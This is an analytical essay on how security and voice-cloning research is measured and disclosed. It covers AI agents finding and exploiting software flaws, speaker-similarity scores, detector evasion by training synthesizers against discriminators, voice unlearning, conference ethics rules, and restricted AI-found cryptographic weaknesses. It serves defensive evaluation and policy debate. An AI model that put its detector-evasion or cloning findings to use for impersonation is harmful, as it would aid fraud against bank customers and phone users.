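The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, measured repairs directly. Its organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and in the August 2025 final the entrants' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity and repaired most of the 22 in its next release.

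These results show that AI agents can help defenders, but a *CyberGym* score doesn't measure that help, because it only credits agents for triggering flaws, not for repairing them. An agent can be much better at the first than the second. In a preliminary experiment in 2025, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 write repairs and judged only 15% of them equivalent to the human versions, though some of the others may also have been valid.

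The balance between attack and defence can also change quickly. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them. It turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a similar test a few weeks later, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Hacking benchmarks share one of the RSA contest's advantages, since their targets are competition puzzles or flaws that programmers have already repaired. But while a user of RSA can estimate from a record of 896 bits how long their encryption will remain secure, a hospital can't make the same estimate for its systems from a benchmark score of 83.1%. RSA users can also switch to a longer key, whereas each software flaw needs its own repair, which every user then has to install. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still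 unpatched.

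## Proposals to change what papers measure

A benchmark that counts only triggered flaws gives developers no credit for repairing them, and a voice cloning paper that reports only similarity to the original speaker gives them no credit for keeping clones detectable. Some researchers would leave such work open to everyone but change which results it reports.

### Responsible Evaluation for text-to-speech

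The broadest proposal for synthetic speech comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*. Two of them work at Microsoft. What they call Responsible Evaluation has three levels:

1. Fidelity and accuracy: a score should reflect what a system can really do.
2. Comparability, standardisation and transferability: readers should be able to compare scores from different papers.
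3. Governance, fairness and security: evaluations should also cover consent for training data, quality for different groups of speakers, and misuse.

The order matters, because a comparison of faulty scores is worthless however carefully researchers standardise it.

The speaker similarity score (SIM) can be inaccurate and is hard to compare across papers. Yang and colleagues write that background noise, the recording channel and the words spoken can change it, and that listeners notice little improvement once the score is high. Developers also calculate it differently. VALL-E's developers left the supplied recording out of the comparison, while VALL-E 2's included it. The same genuine speech scores 0.754 under one convention and 0.905 under the other.

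Yang and colleagues observe that standard evaluations largely ignore fraud, disinformation and attacks on voice logins. They recommend that papers test whether somebody can detect and trace synthetic speech, for instance through a watermark, an inaudible signal that the developer adds and software can find later, but they don't ask developers to report how often clones pass a voice login. They would still use verification models to measure similarity, but prefer models trained on many languages.

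Yang and colleagues also recommend an "audio Turing test", which measures whether listeners can tell machine speech from human speech, to separate systems that all sound nearly human. This recommendation is in tension with watermarking, although a system could do well on the test and still carry a watermark. They give no rule for a developer who can improve one only by making the other worse.

Yang and colleagues answer two objections to their proposals. Some practitioners fear that more metrics would burden companies and fragment the field. Yang and colleagues reply that fields often try many measures before settling on a few. That is true, but speech researchers have already settled on one measure, SIM, largely because it was convenient. Other practitioners worry that strict rules on data would slow progress, especially for languages with few recordings. Yang and colleagues point to legal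 exceptions such as fair use, but concede that the problem remains.

### A similarity score fitted to listeners

Developers could replace SIM with a network trained to predict what people hear. They would play pairs of recordings to listeners, collect ratings of how alike the voices sound, and adjust the network's settings, *φ*, to bring its predictions close to the average rating:

minimise over *φ*: average of (predicted similarity − listeners' average rating)²

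Researchers have had the data to do this for years. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (2022) used 730,308 ratings from 788 trained listeners, with at least 20 listeners for each example because individuals disagreed considerably. *SVSNet+* (2024) predicts similarity using ratings from the voice conversion contests. In *VoxSim* (2024), Ahn, Kim and colleagues collected nearly 70,000 ratings and found that a predictor trained on them also worked on the 2018 contest's recordings.

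Those collections contain few recent clones. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, and gathered 124,876 answers about 100 public figures. Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when a clone followed a real recording of the same speaker, and 31% of the time when both recordings were real and from the same speaker, so much of their doubt about clones also applied to real recordings.

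Tang and Groh then tested eleven existing speech models. Listeners disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict them, so the researchers split the listeners into random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed. They divided each model's squared correlation with listeners by this reliability. For the best model:

0.656² / 0.705 = 0.61

It therefore explained 61% of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Its equal error rate as a speaker verifier was 12%, yet it matched listeners' judgements as well as models with rates below 2% did. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding with natural speech that a more accurate verifier does not necessarily measure likeness better.

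SIM also overstates how much clones sound like the original speaker to listeners. For all eleven models, when a clone or a blend of two voices had a high cosine similarity to the original, listeners accepted it less often than the models' results on real recordings predicted. Nearly all the artificial voices came from one commercial system, so the size of this effect may differ for other systems.

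None of the eleven models was trained on listeners' judgements, so the benchmark shows room for improvement but not that a score fitted to those judgements would do better. Tang and Groh tried a simple adjustment, giving each number in a model's embedding its own weight to match listeners' judgements, but the six models built to recognise speakers hardly improved. A useful score may need a network trained for the purpose from the start.

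Tang and Groh suggest that a bank could run such a network as an extra check, to reject clones that verification software accepts but that sound like someone else to people. If banks did this, the replacement for SIM would become a security metric too, and developers who trained on it would again be training against a bank's defence.

### Detectability as a property to keep

A developer could also report how often detectors catch a system's output and treat a drop in that rate as a defect. Customers would lose little if people and detectors respond to different features of the output, and there is good evidence that they do. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. A detector scored 94.5%, better than the listeners and about the same as the 95.5% recorded in 2021, even though speech had become much more convincing in between.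 The study also warns that detectors often fail on systems that are new to them.

Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* how a system can become harder to detect without anyone intending it. They worked with F5-TTS, in which one network produces a plan of the sound and another turns it into audio. They trained the planning network further against a new discriminator, as in a GAN, without using the detectors from their later tests.

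| Measure, on one set of English recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted naturalness, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.41 |
| SIM | 0.724 | 0.725 |
| Word error rate | 2.98% | 2.95% |
| First detector's EER | 15.46% | 19.42% |
| Second detector's EER | 12.38% | 16.04% |
| Third detector's EER | 28.75% | 47.67% |

A conventional results table would contain only the top three rows, and a reader would see no reason to prefer either version. With the detector rows, a developer could keep the more detectable version without any measured loss of quality. But the quality measures were all automatic, so listeners might have heard a difference.

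Shin and colleagues also found that about half of the first detector's rise came from loudness. Adjusting the original system's output to the new version's volume raised the EER from 15.46% to 17.50%. Anyone who reports detectability needs this kind of control, or readers will mistake a change in volume for a change in the speech.

The new column would hold the same number that organisers of voice conversion competitions once asked entrants to raise, so a developer of fraud software could sort the table in the opposite order and pick the system at the top. The change would still give a different incentive to the many developers who have no interest in fraud and work on whatever reviewers reward.

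### Reporting an attack with its repair

A detector may miss fakes because they contain no trace of synthesis, or because it has not learned to recognise the traces they contain. To distinguish between these explanations, Shin and colleagues retrained the first detector on about 2,580 of the new system's recordings, each paired with genuine speech. They did this twice, using two collections of voices, and tested each retrained detector on speakers who were not in its training data.

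| What the detector had to catch (EER) | Before retraining | Retrained on collection 1 | Retrained on collection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updated F5-TTS | 19.42% | 7.46% | 1.71% |
| The original F5-TTS | 15.46% | 5.92% | 1.42% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 1.92% | 1.90% | 3.20% |
| ASVspoof 2021, voice login task | 2.87% | 3.35% | 8.35% |
| Fakes collected in the wild | 7.46% | 9.53% | 10.66% |

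A paper that reported only the 19.42% figure would have suggested that better synthesis was defeating detection. The retrained detectors caught the new speech more easily than the old detector had caught speech from the original system, although neither had trained on that system's output. The speech in the top two rows came from the second collection, which helps explain that column's very low figures. The lower rows show the drawback of retraining, since the detector that did best on F5-TTS became nearly three times as error-prone on the voice login task. Defenders need all these numbers to decide whether to install the update. The experiment covers one synthesizer and one detector design, so it doesn't show how well retraining works in general.

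A repair can be worthless. *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research*, a checklist from the Amsterdam systems security group VUSec, warns against defences that stop every existing attack but fail when an attack is slightly changed. It asks researchers to show how much harder a defence makes an attacker's work, what the attacker can still do, and whether the defence works outside its benchmark. Paired reporting without those answers could encourage token repairs.

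Zhang argues more broadly for rewarding defence research, based on the count of attack and defence papers. Zhang calls for more realistic tests of defences, better ways to put research into use, and more institutional support for work on repairs, but does not specify which incentives would achieve these.

Zhang also discusses two opposing views. The first is that a young field should map its threats before it builds defences, and that attack research can show a threat is weaker than people feared. Zhang accepts this for some areas but argues that researchers have already mapped others well, including adversarial examples and copying models through repeated queries.

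The second objection is more damaging to the proposal. Good defences may already exist, but organisations may not use them because they slow systems down, cost too much or require new hardware. More defence papers would not solve that problem. Zhang replies that defences kept inside companies do not add to shared knowledge, but widens the recommendation to include engineering, maintenance and secure hardware. This concession is sensible, and it applies to paired reporting too, because a retrained detector with an EER of 1.71% in the laboratory does not protect a bank's customers until the bank installs it.

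### Credit for refusing to copy a voice

Whether a voice-cloning system should get a high or low speaker similarity score (SIM) depends on whose voice it is copying. The score should be high for a patient who wants her own voice cloned and low for someone who has refused permission. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured SIM for both kinds of speaker. They chose ten speakers for a version of the cloning system VoiceBox to forget, with about 20 minutes of speech from each, and held back five minutes for testing.

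Deleting those speakers from the training data achieves almost nothing, because the system can copy voices it has never heard. Kim and colleagues therefore trained it to respond wrongly to them. The original system, given only a text, reads it in an arbitrary voice. The new system receives the same text with a protected person's recording, and training pushes it towards that arbitrary voice. For everyone else, it goes on learning to copy:

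loss = 0.2 × copying error for other speakers + 0.8 × distance from the arbitrary voice for protected speakers

| Measure | Original | Retrained without the ten speakers | Trained to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM, protected speakers | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.169 |
| SIM, other speakers | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| Word error rate, other speakers | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Recordings of two different people averaged a SIM of 0.09, and three quarters of pairs scored below about 0.17, so 0.169 is near the top of the normal range for different people. A verification model produced these scores, but ratings from 25 listeners showed the same pattern. On average, they rated likeness to the protected speakers at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. On a scale from −3 to 3, they judged speech quality 0.45 points worse for protected speakers and practically unchanged for others. The new system was also slightly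 worse at repairing noisy recordings and produced a less natural range of voices.

Avoiding the original voice is not enough if the system always makes the same substitution. Somebody could undo a fixed drop in pitch, for instance. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a score for randomness, spk-ZRF, which compares the substitute voices with those the original system produces when it has no voice to copy:

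spk-ZRF = 1 − average divergence between the two sets of voices

The score rose from 0.846 to 0.871. This increase is hard to interpret because another method still scored 0.810 even though it made almost half of protected speakers' words unrecognisable.

People who sound like a protected speaker could lose a service. In a test on such voices, SIM fell only from 0.637 to 0.622, so the system largely distinguished them from the protected speakers. Kim and colleagues also tried to reverse the forgetting. One minute of speech per protected speaker was not enough. With 15 minutes each, SIM for those speakers returned to 0.735, though the system then copied other people badly.

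Forgetting would be most useful to a company that runs a voice-cloning service and controls which version customers use. A fraudster can switch to another system, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge for anyone with enough recordings. People who want protection also have to hand over their voices. Ten speakers is a small test for a service that might receive millions of requests.

### One system in two tables

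Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of a voice cloning system. All the numbers in this example are invented. A conventional table would look like this:

| Invented results | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Listeners' naturalness rating, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| SIM | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The company would release B, and its developers would probably go on training for SIM. A revised table could keep the first two rows and replace the third:

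| Invented results | Version A | Version B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners predicted to hear the same person, consenting speakers | 71% | 71% | Higher |
| Listeners predicted to hear the same person, protected speakers | 8% | 34% | Lower |
| Clones that pass a detector | 10% | 35% | Lower |
| Clones that pass after the detector's retraining | 3% | 12% | Lower |
| Human recordings rejected after retraining | 1% | 4% | Lower |

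The detector keeps the same threshold throughout, as a bank's would. The company would now release A. Listeners were unlikely to hear a difference from B's extra 0.02 of SIM, so B's developers could also drop SIM from the training reward. If the company still wanted to release B, it would first have to improve B's refusals and give samples to detector builders. It would also know that retraining had not fully solved the problem.

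The choice would be harder if listeners rated B's naturalness at 4.7. Somebody who had lost her voice might reasonably want B, while a bank's customers would be safer with A. The revised table shows how much the improvement reduces security, but the company still has to decide whether to accept that reduction.

### Objections to the new measures

Developers will game the new scores as well. Audio8-TTS's realism reward, also fitted to listeners' judgments, needed a penalty for overlong speech. Human listeners are imperfect judges too. Kim and colleagues' listeners rated the original system's clones 4.47 out of 5 for similarity to a sample, but rated other genuine recordings of the same speakers only 3.70. Kim and colleagues told them to consider background noise and acoustic conditions, so a clone could score higher by reproducing those features of the sample.

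Developers can limit gaming by training on one score, testing on another, and paying for a listening panel before they announce a result. Gaming a predictor of listeners' ratings would also do less harm than gaming a verification model. Both mislead readers about a system's quality, but exploiting a verification model may also make the system better at passing voice logins.

Another worry is that weaknesses will go unrepaired if papers stop reporting them. This is a reasonable objection to dropping SIM, to some extent, since a high score is at least a rough warning to banks. Security researchers could give banks a better warning by testing clones against verification software and a detector together, at fixed thresholds. The other three changes would produce more information about weaknesses. But strictly requiring repairs could keep a serious attack from being published because nobody knew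 how to stop it. Reviewers should accept a failed attempt at repair as a valid finding, which would also show defenders how bad the problem is.

A score fitted to listeners' judgements still rewards impersonation. It may be worse than SIM for the victims of telephone fraud, who rely on their own hearing. Tang and Groh acknowledge that knowing which clones listeners accept could help a fraudster. They released their benchmark anyway, without advice on making more acceptable clones, and argue that defenders can use the same knowledge to find dangerous ones. The Human Fooling Rate from *The State Of TTS* also rewards impersonation. Replacing SIM would therefore help banks more than it helps people who answer the telephone, unless developers also report what happens with speakers who have not consented.

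A new score would make older results harder to compare, but many already can't be compared with each other. Yang and colleagues found that developers used from 40 to 1,234 recordings from the same test collection. Researchers could run the new score on old systems whose code or recordings are public. To allow comparison with the rest, they could report SIM beside its replacement for a year or two, though reviewers might keep looking at SIM.

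### Which changes researchers have adopted

Individual research teams have tried all four changes, but none appears to have become a standard requirement for speech papers. Listener-fitted scores are the furthest along, and Audio8-TTS's developers even trained on one, though it measured realism rather than likeness. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports quality scores, including SIM, for three synthesizers before using their speech to test detectors. That paper aimed to build a test for detectors, and synthesizer developers have little reason to copy it while reviewers ask only about quality. Yang and colleagues write that standard evaluations rarely include traceability.

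Speech and image researchers, usually those who work on detection, have retrained detectors on the fakes that defeated them. Kim and colleagues tested their forgetting method in a research experiment on a system they had trained themselves. Zhang's recommendations are the furthest from adoption because a conference or funder would first have to work out what to reward.

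## Conference rules, withheld models and restricted findings

Conferences have unusual power over what researchers report because they decide which papers to accept. Many already have rules about harm, but the current rules at three major conferences, in machine learning, computer security and speech, let authors present how often a defence fails as their main result.

### What the conferences require

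In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad outcomes. It has since dropped that rule. Under the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, ethics and effects on society. They should still consider possible harms but don't have to write a separate section about them. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

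The conference's code of ethics covers voice cloning fairly directly. Under the code, researchers should say whether somebody could use their method for fraud or to impersonate a public figure. Developers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and researchers who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

Enforcement is light. Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review, but ethics reviewers can only comment on it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that it will not publicly label flagged papers, so outsiders can't easily count how often the process changes what a paper reports.

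For its 2026 edition, USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, required an appendix listing everyone the research might affect, the possible harms and the steps taken to reduce them. Authors also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. The guidelines state that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice, and that researchers should report a vulnerability to whoever can repair it as soon as they find it, unless they have strong reasons to wait.

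For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still consider ethics and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers still require a second appendix, in which authors either share their code and data or explain why they can't. They accept the risk of helping attackers as a reason to keep material from the public, but ask authors to show it to reviewers in confidence if possible.

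Interspeech, a major speech conference, publishes many papers on synthetic voices. Its 2026 author instructions include a detailed checklist on claims, data, metrics and statistical significance, with no item on misuse. Authors must also follow the *Code of Ethics for Authors* from ISCA, the association behind the conference. The January 2024 version covers fabrication, plagiarism, copyright, human rights and responsibility for the paper. It doesn't mention misuse either, although ISCA says its checks may go beyond the listed points.

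| Conference | Discussion of possible misuse | Vulnerabilities | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | Follow the owner's disclosure procedure | Give enough information to reproduce the results |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Appendix required | Report at once or justify the delay | Share, or explain why not |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix encouraged | Organisers recommend the 2026 guidelines | Share, or explain why not |
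| Interspeech 2026 | No item | No item | Share code or describe the work in enough detail to reproduce it |

None of these rules limits which numbers authors may emphasise. USENIX comes closest by requiring papers on machine learning security to describe the attacker and say how practical the attack is. Someone reporting a high jailbreak success rate under unrealistic conditions would at least have to discuss those conditions. Interspeech's request for statistical significance might expose a meaningless gain in speaker similarity (SIM), but it doesn't address whether SIM should be the goal.

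The disclosure rules also have a gap, because they apply to papers that expose a vulnerability. RealGen's developers presented the failure of image detectors as evidence that their images looked realistic. A reviewer of such a paper has no obvious reason to ask whether anyone has warned the people who rely on those detectors.

### What researchers wrote about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS required papers to include a statement discussing their possible positive and negative outcomes. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert and colleagues (2021) read the statements in that year's papers on attacking and defending machine learning models. Of the 91 relevant papers, 88 had a statement, but 43 of those statements mentioned no negative impact, and 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Security was the most common worry, raised in 23 statements, usually because somebody might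 misuse a published attack.

The requirement may still have had some effect. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of 100 highly cited papers from 2008 to 2019, only two mentioned a possible negative effect, compared with 45 of these 88. The samples differ in subject, date and fame, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The requirement probably does lead more researchers to write about harm, but neither study shows that it changes what they measure or release.

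Albert and colleagues had a different complaint, that 62 of the statements treated robust models as good in themselves and 38 treated attackers as bad and defenders as good. Only eight rejected the second assumption. They point out that people can also use attacks on models to protect themselves, as with the anti-facial-recognition tools in Zhang's count. Any rule on headline numbers would therefore have to consider whose defence is failing and whom it protects.

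Researchers who build audio generators discussed harm much less often. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, analysed 171 papers from February 2018 to January 2023. Sixty-five per cent described a benefit to society, but only 16 papers, or 9%, discussed any possible harm. Most of those gave it no more than three sentences. Six mentioned fraud or phishing.

Of the 32 papers on text-to-speech, two discussed harm, and one of those appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, when the conference required such discussion. One paper is weak evidence that the requirement had an effect, but the venues in the sample are suggestive. Interspeech published 24 of the 171 papers, more than any other venue, while NeurIPS published six. Barnett classified all the papers alone. The search ended just as zero-shot voice cloning was beginning to spread rapidly, so current papers may discuss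 harm more or less often.

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, when none of the four required a discussion of ethics. They found none in 839 papers, or 73%. Many of these papers were theoretical or proposed better defences, so their authors may have seen little to discuss.

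Security researchers tend to discuss ethics where there is an established procedure to follow. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, which often need approval from an ethics board, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only about a fifth of the others. Disclosure of vulnerabilities came up in 257 papers, but only 159 weighed risks against benefits or described how to reduce the risks. Researchers seem to follow a rule most reliably when it specifies an action, such as telling a manufacturer about a flaw. A rule on security metrics would probably work better if it called for a particular number, such as a detector's error rate after retraining, rather than reflection. The published record also leaves out the most complete kind of restraint, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues note, because nobody can count research that people chose not to do or publish.

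### Voice models that companies withheld

Of the 16 teams in Barnett's sample that discussed harm, two said they would withhold their code or models because of possible misuse. One had built Guided-TTS 2, which could copy a voice from ten seconds of untranscribed speech. That team kept its code private but predicted that people were highly likely to misuse this kind of technology anyway.

Large companies also published research on speech models while withholding the models themselves. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a system that could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. It published a paper and sample recordings, and described a classifier that could recognise Voicebox's output, but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. A year later Microsoft researchers published a paper on VALL-E 2, which they described as the first zero-shot system to match human speech.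 Microsoft said it had no plans to use the system in a product or release it to the public.

In October 2024, 16 months after Voicebox and four months after VALL-E 2, another team released F5-TTS with its code and trained model. Like Voicebox, F5-TTS learns by filling in missing speech from the text and the surrounding audio. Outsiders can't run the withheld models, so they can't check exactly how close F5-TTS came to matching them. Kim and colleagues trained their own version of Voicebox for an experiment that taught it to forget ten speakers. By 2026 Jin and colleagues had 18 open-source cloning systems to test.

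Meta withheld the Voicebox model but published its scores and a description of how it had achieved them. It reported a similarity score of 0.681, against 0.580 for VALL-E, and a word error rate of 1.9%, against 5.9%. A rival laboratory could treat the scores as a capability target and use the description to work towards it, although neither would help a fraudster without technical skills.

Withholding the model probably did some good by keeping an easy tool away from unskilled people for a while, but it is much less likely to have slowed the research. Leaving out the score might not have slowed it either, since rivals had commercial reasons to improve cloning and could already compare their systems with older ones.

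A company that wants to help defenders could give detector builders a large set of recordings for retraining, keep the model private and leave the similarity score out of its announcement. Meta's classifier was a step in that direction, but people outside the company needed Voicebox recordings to improve their own detectors.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for comparing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. The comparison leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so an unfavourable balance doesn't by itself mean that researchers should keep a result secret.

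Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the research but too little to have discovered it. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. A paper mainly helps skilled teams, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. This difference is the best argument for withholding a voice model while publishing the paper.

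Publication can help defenders by revealing a danger or helping someone find a repair, but the repair has to exist and people have to be able to install it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their preference for openness from software security without checking whether the same conditions applied to AI.

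Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a harder case is the 2019 theft in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. A detector could help, but a company might have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. They tentatively conclude, by argument rather than by counting cases, that publication does more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

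Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject this excuse, arguing that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The release of F5-TTS shows that one company's restraint achieves little if others don't share it. That is a reason for conferences to set a common rule, which no single laboratory can do.

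### The lattice results

Two sets of discoveries in late 2026 tested these ideas outside speech and images. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal AI model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in cryptography the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Breaking the encryption means solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Some planned replacements for RSA rely on such problems being hard, even for quantum computers.

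*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from The Record, reports that one of the papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, though faster than any fixed power of its size. A typical formula of each kind shows the difference for a problem of size *n* = 1,024:

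exponential: 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴ steps

quasi-polynomial: *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* = 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps

These formulas are illustrations, not the actual running time of Anthropic's attack. They show how an algorithm can be a major theoretical advance and still take too many steps to break a real key.

Outside experts could check what the results meant because Anthropic had published them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on structured lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, after its own assessment, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

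By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this was a good case for publication. Attackers got nothing they could use against the current standards, and would need a powerful quantum computer to run the algorithm. Defenders learned that some structured lattices were weaker than they had thought, and had time to study the problem before the attack improved.

### The findings that the laboratories restricted

The second set of discoveries concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December, American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in it and called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and were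 unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

Both companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not name any affected algorithm.

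The same questions give a different answer here from the one they give for the lattice results:

| Question | Lattice attack | Restricted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it? | Probably | Probably, since two companies did so separately |
| Could attackers use it now? | Not against the US standards | The companies say there is no immediate threat, but outsiders can't check |
| Is there a repair? | The US standards don't yet need one | Yes, the post-quantum standards |
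| Can the repair spread quickly? | Designers have time to study the problem | No, many organisations will need years |

There is a strong case for withholding the method, because attackers would gain much more from it than defenders would, at least until most organisations had switched to post-quantum cryptography. An engineer can install the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones, because the new standards use different mathematics. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, where the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

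The switch will be slow. The factoring records showed that many email operators still use short keys that cryptographers have warned about for years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. The new date may be the most useful information in their statement, because it shows how seriously they take findings that nobody else can read.

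The decision to keep the algorithm's name secret is harder to judge. The name would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. The announcement already helps attackers a little by showing that a search for such weaknesses can succeed. A published score for a withheld voice model helps rivals in the same way, but gives them a much clearer target.

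### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser responded to the lattice results that week with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stopped looking, others could still find the same weaknesses and might not warn anyone.

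The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement did not announce a pause and cited Goldwasser in support of continuing.

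Her argument also implies that if others are likely to make the same discoveries, restricting the findings only delays the danger. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that the delay may be short. Restriction is therefore most useful if organisations use the delay to replace their cryptography, and it becomes less useful as more laboratories become able to repeat the work.

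### What secrecy costs

Without the findings, outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and the official accounts are hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information safe. Both could be true if the danger is serious but either not immediate or limited to a few systems.

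Users of particular systems also don't know whether the findings affect them. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. The people responsible for such a system have to choose between an expensive emergency replacement and a potentially dangerous delay.

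When laboratories withhold an attack, outside researchers can't check it for mistakes, work out whether the weakness extends to related systems or design a more efficient repair. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their testing by saying that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That process has depended on outsiders being able to study one another's attacks. If the most capable models and their most important results stay private, a university cryptographer may spend a year defending a system that a company already knows how to break.

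Secrecy also makes the companies harder to hold to account. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need in order to judge whether the work is safe and ethical. In this case the companies that made the discoveries also helped decide what the public would hear about them.

The companies could reduce some of these drawbacks without publishing the method by showing the findings in confidence to a panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers, including academics who work for neither the companies nor the government. USENIX already asks authors to do something similar by letting reviewers examine material that is too risky to release. If a weakness makes a practical attack possible, a company could also prove it by breaking a public challenge key, since anyone can check a factoring record without knowing how it was achieved.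 Attackers would learn from that proof which system to study, so it would be safer to wait until most users had moved away from it.
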